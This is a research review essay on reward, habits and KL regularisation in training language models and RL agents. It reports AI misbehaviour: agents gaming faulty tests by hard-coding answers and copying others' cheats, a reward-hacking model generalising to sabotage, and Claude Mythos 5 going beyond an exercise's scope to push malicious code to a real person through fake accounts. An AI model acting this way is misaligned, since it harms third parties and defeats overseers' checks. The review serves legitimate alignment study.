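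Rejecting cheats only partly prevented later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone. But in another experiment, 33% of agents cheated when the record was empty and they had read only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, so instructions can matter as much as examples.

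Outcomes clearly influenced this copying, as they would not for a value-free habit. Agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record labeled it accepted than when it was rejected or unlabeled, and adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Agents also did not simply follow the most common action. After seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission, and that any visible cheat shows agents a method that works. The method would remain useful even after a reviewer rejected it.

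The effect varied between models and faded when the context changed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Within one conversation, 70% of Luna agents cheated again on a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid leaves open whether training on records of accepted cheating would make the behavior last. If developers treated acceptance as a mark of quality and trained on those records, behavior cloning would make the cheats more likely even when the model had no such record in its context.

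### When self-training helps and when it drifts

Self-training sharpens useful behavior when the model already produces good outputs often enough and the procedure gives them more weight than bad ones. That weight can come from an outside test, from the model's own checks if it judges outputs better than it writes them, or from truncated sampling, which removes improbable errors without identifying any correct programs. Lee and Liang trained on every accepted solution and found that more practice alone does not ensure improvement.

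Learning from its own outputs narrows a model's behavior when selection favors one successful approach over others that would also work, or when its training data is repeatedly replaced with small samples of those outputs. Narrowing can still raise scores on familiar problems, so a developer who tests only those may miss the loss of variety. Zhang and colleagues' results show that narrowing is avoidable even with raw outputs.

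A model is most likely to drift from its intended goal when it can change the standard used to score it. This can happen when the labels come from a majority vote of the model's own answers and are updated as it trains. Fixed labels prevent this, but they can still be wrong. Only information from outside the model can reveal a mistake that it consistently makes and marks as correct.

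## Penalties that hold a model near its earlier policy

Shafayat and colleagues stabilized self-training by holding the labels fixed while the model changed. With a KL penalty, developers usually hold the reference policy fixed instead. The penalty pulls the model toward its old behavior, and how closely that pull resembles a habit depends mainly on whether the reference stays fixed or follows the model's recent behavior.

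### The best policy under a penalty

Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference policy and β sets how heavily departures from it are penalized. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the actions that π takes, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. Suppose a reference policy writes long programs (A) 99% of the time and short ones (B) 1%, and short programs get 1 more reward. Writing each kind half the time would raise the average reward by 0.49, with a divergence of 0.5 × log(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.99), or about 1.61. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.16, so the change raises the reward minus the penalty. At β = 1 the penalty is 1.61, so the change lowers it.

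The best of all possible policies is

π*(a) = π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where r(a) is the reward for action a and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(a) = β log(π*(a)/π₀(a)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise. The objective is therefore highest at π*.

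With two actions, the best odds of B to A are the reference odds multiplied by exp(reward difference/β). In the example, the reference odds are 1 to 99 and the reward difference is 1.

| β | Factor applied to the odds of B | Best probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

At β = 1, even a perfectly trained model still writes the worse kind of program 97% of the time, because the objective penalizes departures from the old policy so heavily.

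The penalty works somewhat like a spring. It exerts no pull at the reference policy, and its pull grows with distance from that policy, not with repetition. Training raises the log-odds of B as long as the reward difference exceeds β times the distance the log-odds have moved from the reference.

Software cannot compute π* by listing every possible program, so it approximates π* by sampling. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common method, which estimates the penalty at each token as β times the difference between the token's log-probability under the current policy and under the reference. If a token has a probability of 0.5 under the current policy and 0.1 under the reference, its penalty is 0.16 at β = 0.1. The reward usually arrives only at the end of the output.

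*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an output with zero probability under the reference policy can never gain any, however high its reward. Language models usually give every token some probability, but the probability of a long output can be extremely small. For an output to rise from a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to about one half, its reward would have to exceed that of the alternatives by 46 times β.

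### Reward as evidence

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of new evidence to give an updated, or posterior, probability. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. In the example, the prior favors long programs by 99 to 1. At β = 1, the reward counts as evidence of 2.7 to 1 for short programs, which is too weak to overturn the prior. At β = 0.1, it counts as evidence of 22,026 to 1.

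Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why developers need a penalty. If training maximizes reward alone and one output scores highest, the best policy produces that output every time, even if thousands of others are nearly as good. A perfect reward and unlimited exploration would not prevent this. With the penalty, the target of training is a whole distribution of outputs, which preserves much of the original model's fluency and variety. They conclude that the method works because it moves the model toward the right distribution, not because it maximizes reward. They note in support that related methods work well by reducing the distance to a target distribution without maximizing any reward.

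They also acknowledge that their account does not explain why average reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training, and that it offers little help in choosing β. The second gap limits the analogy with ordinary Bayesian reasoning, where the strength of evidence depends on how it was produced. Here the developer sets that strength by choosing β, so a badly flawed reward counts as much as an accurate one if β is the same.

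When a program earns a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing, lowering β toward zero moves the best policy toward the reference policy with its failures removed. The passing programs keep their relative frequencies. If 90% of the reference policy's passing programs were long, 90% of the trained model's programs would be too.

### Fixed and moving references

Mao and colleagues say the reference is usually a frozen copy of the starting model. Some methods instead reset it periodically to the current policy. Suppose training at β = 1 reaches the best policy in each round, and the developer either keeps the original reference or resets it after every round.

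| Round | Probability of B, fixed reference | Probability of B, reference reset each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 16.9% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 35.5% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 60% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 99.6% |

With resets, every round multiplies the odds of B by 2.7, so the probability of B passes one half in the fifth round. Five rounds at β = 1 lead to the same policy as a fixed reference at β = 0.2. In Bayesian terms, resetting the reference means counting the same evidence once per round.

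Resetting the reference and weakening the penalty can still give different results in practice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a fixed reference whose penalty weakened to β/i in round i, so that both methods had the same best policy in every round. Weakening the penalty worked better than keeping it constant, but resets worked better still. The proposed explanation is that a reset holds the model near the good policy it found in the previous round, while a weaker penalty only lets it move further from the original.

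A habit resembles the resetting reference because both follow recent behavior. Suppose that after ten rounds of favoring short programs, the reward became the same for both kinds. The best policy would return to writing short programs 1% of the time with the fixed reference, but would keep writing them 99.6% of the time with the resetting one. With the resetting reference, a later reversal of the reward would also have more to undo the longer the reward had favored short programs.

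Resetting the reference only partly resembles a value-free habit, however. When two actions earn the same reward, a reset reference holds the policy where it is, apart from random changes. If the model chose one action even slightly more often, a strong value-free habit would turn that small lead into a large one. Resetting the reference preserves what reward has built up, but it doesn't strengthen an action just because the model repeats it.

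### Default policies in models of the brain

Several models of human and animal behavior use the same mathematics, but with a reference policy that changes with learning. In *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, an agent maximizes reward minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from a *default policy*. If the default gives two actions equal probability and one action's reward is higher by the penalty coefficient, the agent chooses that action with probability 0.73, as in the paper's two-action illustration.

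In one version, the default policy shifts slightly toward each action the agent takes, much as a habit strength does. The researchers trained this agent for 1,000 episodes to reach a goal in a four-room maze. When they moved the goal to another spot in the same room, the trained default helped the agent, because most of the old route was still right. When they moved it to a different room, the agent tended to enter the old room first and did worse than an agent whose default treated all directions equally.

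This kind of model can explain insensitivity to devaluation. If an outcome becomes worthless, so that no action brings any reward, exp(r/β) is 1 for every action and the best policy is the default. An animal whose default is to press a lever will therefore keep pressing it. The paper applies the same logic to an experiment in which a cue that rats associated with a food still drew them toward the matching response after they had eaten their fill. Larger rewards move the policy away from the default. In the Stroop task, people name the ink color of a word that spells a different color, and they tend to read the word by mistake. They make fewer mistakes when correct answers earn money, and the model reproduces this because the larger reward outweighs the penalty for leaving the default.

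Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, offer a reason for having a default policy in the first place. (Miller is also the first author of *Habits without Values*.) Their agent has two neural networks that receive the same input. One produces the main policy, which chooses the actions, and the other produces the default. Training maximizes

average reward − λ × (complexity of the default + divergence of the main policy from the default)

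The complexity term favors a simple default policy, so the default captures what the agent does most often and the main policy handles the exceptions. Agents trained this way learned related new tasks faster than ordinary agents.

In one simulation, the agent learned to go to whichever of two places a cue indicated, and the cue indicated one place more often. After the researchers disabled the main network, the agent ignored the cue and always went to the more frequent place. In a simulated Stroop task, the default network attended only to the word, and the two policies diverged most when the correct color conflicted with the word. In another simulation, the researchers rewarded an action for varying lengths of time, then gave the reward regardless of whether the agent took the action. The longer the agent had trained, the more slowly it gave up the action, and disabling the default network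 reduced this effect. The agent tended to repeat recent choices regardless of reward, as rats do in the same task, but an agent without a default network did not.

Other researchers describe habits directly as priors. In the model in *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* (Bogacz, 2020), the habit system supplies a prior over actions, and the goal-directed system estimates how likely each action is to bring the desired reward. Bogacz multiplies the two to derive the compromise between habit and reward mentioned earlier. Consistent behavior makes the prior more certain, which gives it more weight.

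In *Balancing control*, Schwöbel, Markovic and colleagues (2019) propose a prior over whole sequences of actions, based on how often the agent has chosen each one. A parameter they call habitual tendency sets how quickly the prior forms, and they suggest it could explain why people differ. For example, if an agent starts with a count of 1 for each of two sequences and then chooses the first sequence 20 times, the prior for that sequence rises to 21/22, or 95%. If it starts with counts of 100, the same 20 choices raise the prior only to 55%.

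The agent also keeps separate habits for different contexts, which it has to infer from its results. In *An Active Inference Perspective on Habit Learning*, Schwöbel, Marković and Kiebel (2019) tested this in simulations with two slot machines. When the better machine stayed the same for 100 trials and then switched suddenly, agents with habits did better than agents without, because habits made their choices more consistent and they could infer from the sudden change that the context was new. When the payoffs changed gradually, nothing was surprising enough to indicate a new context, and the agents with habits stayed with the worse machine long after the switch.

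Some evidence suggests that people have such a prior. Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025) found in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* that a combination of seeking reward and repeating earlier action sequences best explained the choices of 70 participants.

### How these defaults differ from a pure habit

In all of these models, reward affects the default mainly by changing the behavior that the default copies. The same is true of the habit controller in Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's model when a goal-directed controller guides choices. Bogacz and Schwöbel's models and the learning version of the maze agent are close to a value-free habit, because their defaults count or copy the agent's own actions and would strengthen a bad action as readily as a good one.

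Moskovitz and colleagues' default is less like a pure habit because it copies the main policy's full set of probabilities, not the single action the agent happened to take. The mouse that went left 500 times because an experimenter had blocked the other port would form a strong value-free habit. But if its main policy still favored neither port, a default that copied that policy would also favor neither. The complexity term may also keep a frequent but complicated pattern of behavior from ever becoming part of the default.

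The default also affects behavior differently from the habits in Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's model, which compete with values for control. In Moskovitz and colleagues' model, the main policy always makes the final choice, but it is penalized for departing from the default. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, the published version of their work, adds that most earlier models with such a penalty kept the default fixed.

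A language model's reference policy is also usually fixed, but it comes mostly from text and example answers that people or other models wrote, rather than from actions the model repeated. The shared formula supports comparing a KL penalty with these theories of habit, but the usual frozen reference corresponds to a habit that formed before the task began and can no longer change.

### Protection against a flawed reward

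Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones they will prefer. Its predictions are least reliable for answers unlike those it learned from. A penalty that keeps the language model near its reference policy should therefore limit how far it can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers had a large reward model, which they called the gold model, play the part of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then trained GPT-3-era language models to score well on the smaller ones. The gold score at first rose and later fell, even as the score that the model was training on continued to rise. It closely followed the formula

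gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. According to this formula, the model loses its entire gain once the divergence reaches about 7.4 times the value at which the gold score peaks.

Staying close to the starting policy thus protected the model, but the explicit penalty helped only by making the model stop sooner, as ending training early would have done. At any given divergence, the penalty let the model earn more from the flawed reward but left the gold score about the same. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes early stopping as an implicit form of KL regularization, although the exact Bayesian result probably does not apply to it.

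Gao and colleagues warned that their finding might depend on the training settings. The later experiments with reference resets support that caution, because the way researchers applied the penalty affected the results. PPO, the policy gradient method Gao and colleagues used, also implicitly penalizes departures from a recent version of the policy, which slows the model's movement away from its starting policy.

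KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of danger. Suppose a reference policy produces one meaningless text once in a million responses, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1,000 when ordinary responses score around 1. Raising that text to 1% of responses would add about 10 to the average reward but only 0.08 to the divergence, while picking the best of eight ordinary responses creates a divergence of 1.2. The penalty is an average over responses, so it can stay small even when a rare, severe scoring error greatly raises the reward.

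The penalty protects even less against faults that the reference policy already has. On a very hard task, 98% of the reference policy's programs might fail, while 1% solve the task honestly and 1% pass by hard-coding the expected answers. At β = 0.1, the policy that maximizes the objective would hard-code the answers almost half the time. Both ways of passing are equally common under the reference policy and earn the same reward, so neither the reward nor the penalty favors the honest one.

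### Old faults and narrower outputs

A strong penalty can also keep a model from improving. In the first example, it left the better kind of program at 2.7%. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that in a mathematical reasoning experiment, a much larger KL coefficient delayed the collapse of a long training run, but accuracy stayed well below that of the paper's proposed method, which varies the prompts. The paper's explanation is that the penalty kept the model too close to the base model to explore.

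Researchers disagree about whether the penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a model comes to produce only one or a few of the acceptable outputs. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every action some probability, so does the best policy, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. By contrast, a paper by GX-Chen and colleagues, cited in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), is titled *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse*.

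The formula is compatible with both positions. In the first example, lowering β to 0.05 leaves long programs with a probability of about two in ten million, which is above zero but too low for users to see one in practice. Small differences in reward can have a similar effect. If the reference writes two good programs equally often and a reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.9, the best policy at β = 0.02 produces the first 148 times as often as the second. When two programs earn exactly the same reward, the best policy keeps them in their original proportions, so the penalty preserves the reference's variety but does not add to it.

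A real network may also be unable to represent the best policy exactly, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β then favors narrow policies. Suppose half of the reference policy's programs pass, and the network can learn either of two policies. One writes many kinds of program and passes 98% of the time, with a divergence of 0.6. The other always writes the same correct program, which the reference policy writes 1% of the time, and has a divergence of 4.6. At β = 0.01, the varied policy has the higher total, 0.974 to 0.954. At β = 0.001, the narrow policy has the higher total, 0.995 to 0.979, because passing 2 percentage points more often outweighs the penalty for losing nearly all of the variety.

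In that example, the reward pushes the model to narrow its outputs, and the penalty is too weak to prevent it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that maximizing average reward causes the collapse, while the KL term only counteracts it and needs careful tuning to succeed.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) uses a simplified model of training to show that outputs can narrow even without a reference policy. Suppose a model uses correct method X 30% of the time and correct method Y 20%, and otherwise fails. With the average reward of 0.5 as the baseline, each success has an advantage of 0.5. The expected increase in X's logit is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 times the learning rate, while Y's is only 0.10. X's lead over Y grows although both methods earn the same reward, and in the simplified model X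 eventually becomes the only method used.

This is one of the more habit-like effects in ordinary training with reward. The model samples X more often than Y, so X receives more of the reinforcement. Repetition alone isn't enough, because the baseline cancels its effect and X must succeed to gain. A KL penalty would pull X and Y back toward their original proportions, so it would limit this habit-like tendency even though it anchors the model to old behavior.

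### Staying close without a penalty

Training with reward can keep a model near its earlier policy even when nothing in the objective requires it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. They compared GRPO, using a simple reward for success and no KL penalty, with fine-tuning on example answers. Models trained either way could do well on the new tasks, but those trained with reward kept nearly all their performance on older, unrelated tests, while those trained on example answers lost much of theirs.

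The best predictor of this forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model on the new task. The researchers trained a small network to respond to a picture of a digit by naming any digit of the same parity. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network and 71% in the language models. The researchers also worked out which correct labels would change the network least, and fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than training with reward. Forgetting therefore depended on how far the final policy was from the original, rather than on the training method.

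Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of training with reward to the source of its examples. A policy gradient adjusts the probabilities of outputs that the model already produces, so it tends to find a solution close to the current model. Training on answers written by someone else may pull the model further away. In a comparison of four methods, those that sampled from the current model preserved old abilities better, whether or not they also learned from failures.

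This result fits the evidence that training with reward narrows outputs, since the reward-trained models were closer to the original than the fine-tuned ones, but not as close as possible. It also means a model can keep old behavior because of how it samples, without a penalty or a habit preserving it.

Not all current methods include the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes it as typical of training on human feedback, where it limits how much a model exploits errors in the reward model. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026) applies it to a specialist model for materials science to prevent damage to the model's language, changes in format and exploitative outputs. In training on mathematics and code, where software can check the answers, several methods have removed or weakened the penalty. *SAGE* (2026) reports that doing so can broaden the range of problems a model solves when given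 many attempts, but often makes training unstable and leads to reward hacking or lower accuracy on the first attempt. The largest developers may use different methods for their own models than those published in these papers.

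## Whether old behavior survives a change of reward

A KL penalty can preserve old behavior, but some models keep old behavior without one. In animals, the devaluation test helps researchers decide whether such behavior is a habit. AI researchers can run a similar test either by changing what an outcome is worth while the model's weights stay fixed, or by changing the reward and continuing training.

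### Two versions of the devaluation test

Manusky and colleagues' mice could learn nothing new about the lever during the test, but each mouse could presumably feel that it was full. A language model with fixed weights has no equivalent of a full stomach and can respond only to its input. If nothing in the input indicates that the scoring rule has changed, a model that pursues reward and a model that follows a routine will both behave as they did before. Persistence in this version of the test therefore does little to distinguish the two unless the model has information about the change.

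To check for that knowledge, an experimenter could offer the mouse a free drink to confirm that it no longer wants one, or ask a model, in a separate conversation, what its actions would bring about. If the model answers correctly but acts as before, ignorance doesn't explain its behavior. A change in behavior is also ambiguous, because a model that reads about a new rule may treat it as an instruction. Højmark and colleagues reduced this problem by training o3 on documents that changed its beliefs about its grader.

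If training continues under the new reward, a policy gradient will eventually replace the old behavior, as long as the model sometimes tries something better. The speed of the change is more informative than whether it happens, but it depends heavily on how strongly the model favored the old behavior. Suppose action A used to earn a reward of 1 and action B earned 0, and the rewards then swap. With the average reward as the baseline, a policy gradient raises the log-odds of B by an average of 2αp(1 − p) per sample, where α is the learning rate and p is the probability of A. The table shows how long the change takes when α is 0.1, ignoring chance variation.

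| Probability of A when the rewards swap | Samples until A and B are equally likely |
|---|---|
| 90% | 66 |
| 99% | 541 |
| 99.9% | 5,064 |

The model with the strongest initial preference changes slowly because it hardly ever samples B. Moving from even odds to 99% under the original reward also takes 541 samples, so the preference takes as long to undo as it took to build. But in the earlier example of a value-free habit, practice beyond 500 choices hardly delayed the reversal further. Long training can therefore make a behavior very persistent even when the learning rule has no repetition term. A fair test for habit has to compare behaviors that were equally probable when the reward changed.

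Relearning speed can also show whether retraining erased a behavior. If a model loses a behavior during retraining and later relearns it faster than a similar model learns it for the first time, the retraining suppressed the behavior without erasing it.

### Running past the coin

The video game agent that kept running to the right after experimenters moved its coin is an early example of the first version of the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents to play CoinRun from the pixels on the screen. An agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. Software generates many different levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing one sequence of moves.

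During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put the coin in random places that the agent could reach and gave the agent no further training. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

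The raw scores are misleading because an agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. When the trained agent missed the coin, it kept moving right.

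Generalization from the training data explains this better than repetition does, even though the agent had moved right in thousands of levels. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in just 2% of levels, and those agents were much better at going to it. Running to the right-hand end still worked in the other 98%, so they must have had almost as much practice at it, and a tendency that depended only on practice should have been almost as strong. The few unusual levels mattered because they showed that the coin, not the end of the level, earned the reward.

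Later work supports this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later found coins anywhere. But a little variety is not always enough. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, the agents still relied partly on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

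Assuming that the agent wanted reward does little to explain its behavior. The coin was always at the right-hand end in training, so an agent that wanted the 10 points would still have had to guess whether they came from getting the coin or from reaching the end.

The agents also learned to estimate future reward, but their behavior did not match the estimate. PPO trains a critic alongside the policy, and this critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. Its estimate peaked with the agent just left of the end wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached the wall, leaving the place with the highest estimated value. As in the trained learner that Greenstreet and colleagues simulated, the value estimate did not control the agent's actions.

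The agents' behavior in another of the experiments looks more like a habit. They earned reward for opening chests, and each chest required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agents still routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, continuing a step that had once been useful. However, reward had favored collecting keys throughout training, so the idea that reward strengthened this routine explains the result as well as repetition does.

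### Returning to earlier behavior after retraining

The CoinRun agents had no chance to learn from the moved coin. Language models often do get further training, and they can still return to earlier behavior. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji and colleagues (2024) argue that language models are elastic, meaning that they resist training that moves them away from what they learned in pretraining, the first stage, where they learn to predict text, and quickly return when later training pushes them back. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains that, according to the theory, pretraining text influences a model much more because there is vastly more of it than of the examples developers use to make the model helpful and safe.

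To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues compared saved copies of a model from successive stages of training. They trained the earlier copy on data from the later stage, and the later copy on data from the earlier stage. The later copy had a lower training loss (smaller prediction errors) than the earlier one for every model and dataset they tried.

This result has more ordinary explanations than a pull toward the past. The later copy had already been through the earlier stage, so it may have been relearning something it had partly retained, while the earlier copy was learning something new. The two directions also use different data, so if the earlier stage's text was easier to predict, training backward would give a lower loss even without elasticity.

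*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* also reports a finding that is harder to reconcile with habits. Models trained on more examples of good behavior performed better at first, but deteriorated faster when researchers then trained them on bad examples. If practice made good behavior habitual, more practice should have slowed the decline.

The theory still gives a large role to quantity, as Thorndike's law of exercise does, but here the "exercise" is predicting text that mostly came from people rather than repeating the model's own actions. The explanation does not involve reward, so the experiments provide no evidence about whether models pursue it.

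*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* extends the theory to individual training examples, arguing that a model reverts most readily when it trains on examples that differ greatly from its own predictions. Under the cloning rule, such examples would have large effects anyway. If an example contains a word to which the model gave a probability of 0.01, the error a − p is 0.99, compared with 0.1 for a word to which it gave a probability of 0.9. Large changes after surprising examples are therefore evidence of a special pull toward pretraining only if the model moves further toward its pretrained behavior than the examples themselves would require.

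Retraining can also miss the situations in which the old behavior occurs. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then used reward to train it on programming tasks from the company's own training. The model learned to cheat and also began to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious users. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

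Repetition of cheating cannot by itself explain the sabotage, because the model had not practiced sabotage. The model must have generalized from cheating to other kinds of misbehavior. The survival of this misbehavior in agent tasks is less informative, because either habit or reward could explain it. In Miller and colleagues' model, a habit weakens only when the animal does something else in the same situation. A routine that reward strengthened could also survive if retraining never reached the situations that trigger it.

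### Reward hacking from honest examples

In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, training rewarded cheating. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (Azarbal and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can learn to cheat more even from examples in which it never cheats.

Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with visible tests, one of which was wrong. An honest program would fail that test, so the model could pass them all only by writing a special case for it. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and that it would not be rewarded otherwise. The model cheated 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining cheats using another language model and their own inspection, which left 146 examples.

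They then fine-tuned the model on these examples, once with the original prompt and once without it. The answers in the examples were the same both times, and all of them were honest. The model cheated less after training with the prompt, but after training without it, the model cheated more on new problems of the same kind than it had before training.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the programs. It included a mention of the tests in half of the examples, a stated intention to pass them in 32%, and a note that a test was wrong in 20%. Behavior cloning strengthens everything in an example, including reasoning that had no influence on the final program.

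The implied reward, a behavior's share of the training examples divided by its original probability, helps explain why the prompt mattered. Apart from the shares of the examples, the figures for mentioning tests and for honesty without the prompt are invented for illustration.

| | Share of examples | Original probability, with prompt | Implied reward, with prompt | Original probability, without prompt | Implied reward, without prompt |
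|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the tests | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 10% | 5.00 |
| Writes an honest program | 100% | 72% | 1.39 | 97% | 1.03 |

With the prompt, training mainly favors honest programs. Without it, the model is nearly always honest already, so training mainly favors thinking about the tests. Suppose 10% of the model's answers mention tests at first, and the model cheats in 30% of those and in none of the others. Its initial cheating rate is then 3%. If training raises the share of answers that mention tests to 50%, the overall cheating rate rises to 7.5%, even if training also halves the cheating rate in those answers to 15%.

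The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Training without the prompt raised cheating in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often before this training. But every model cheated more after training without the prompt than after training with it. The difference between models fits the explanation above, since a model that already thinks about tests has less to learn from the reasoning and more to learn from the honest programs.

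It remains uncertain whether the reasoning is responsible. Only two of ten randomly chosen examples were as suspicious as the ones the researchers had highlighted; one was borderline and seven looked innocent. Several readers suggested training on the programs alone to see whether the effect depends on the reasoning, and Azarbal agreed that this would be a valuable test. The researchers confirmed the effect only on this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and said it was almost certainly not why leading models cheated at the time.

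Turner suggested that correct labels might still teach the wrong lesson. He considers the result a success for the view behind his predictions, that reward strengthens the computations that produced an action. One reader replied that the experiment supports a narrower claim, that training makes the written reasoning more likely through whatever change in the weights is easiest. According to this reader, that change might not strengthen the computation that originally produced the text.

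This case is the closest here to a value-free habit. Training strengthened whatever reasoning appeared in the examples, whether or not it contributed to an honest program. But the number of repetitions was the same with and without the prompt, so repetition alone cannot explain why one version increased cheating and the other reduced it. What the model learned depended on how its examples differed from what it would otherwise have done in that situation. The model may also have been pursuing reward, because some of its reasoning included an aim to pass the tests. Training could have strengthened that aim or just a tendency to write about tests.

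Developers can use the same effect to improve behavior. In a method that Azarbal calls recontextualization, they have a model answer under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then train it on those answers under a more permissive prompt. If the model cheats 5% of the time under the first prompt and 28% under the second, honest answers have an implied reward of 1.32 (0.95/0.72) and cheating answers have an implied reward of 0.18 (0.05/0.28). Training therefore makes the model more honest even when the prompt permits cheating.

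Prompts can also limit how far a behavior spreads. When MacDiarmid and colleagues told their model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat on the programming tasks, but the misbehavior no longer spread beyond them. So knowing which actions earned reward isn't enough to predict what a model will do elsewhere.

### Replays of an attack on a real person

An incident in July 2026 let researchers test whether information about an action's consequences would stop a model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated computer network. The model had internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions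 outside the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

During the exercise, Mythos 5 had described its target as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have changed what it did. They resumed the task just before the model submitted the code, using an edited summary of its work and simulated tools that could not affect the real internet. They ran this replay 25 times at each of nine levels, adding from 0 to 16 clarifications indicating that the target was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet.

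Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. But when the researchers asked it separately, it needed only about four clarifications to say more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 in 25 runs.

This resembles a devaluation test with fixed weights, in which the separate questions check what information the model has. The comparison is an inference, and it is imperfect because the mice no longer wanted the drink, whereas the clarifications here made the attack harmful but left the flag as valuable as before. A model whose only goal was to complete the task would have had no reason to stop. A closer equivalent would be to tell the model that it had already captured the flag, or that the organizers had canceled the exercise, and see whether it continued.

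Other evidence suggests that the model was pursuing the task. The attack took many steps, and the model changed its methods when something blocked it. In a broader evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. When it did not try, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as being unable to create an account. A fixed response to a familiar situation would be unlikely to produce this flexibility, though a general tendency to persist with tasks might.

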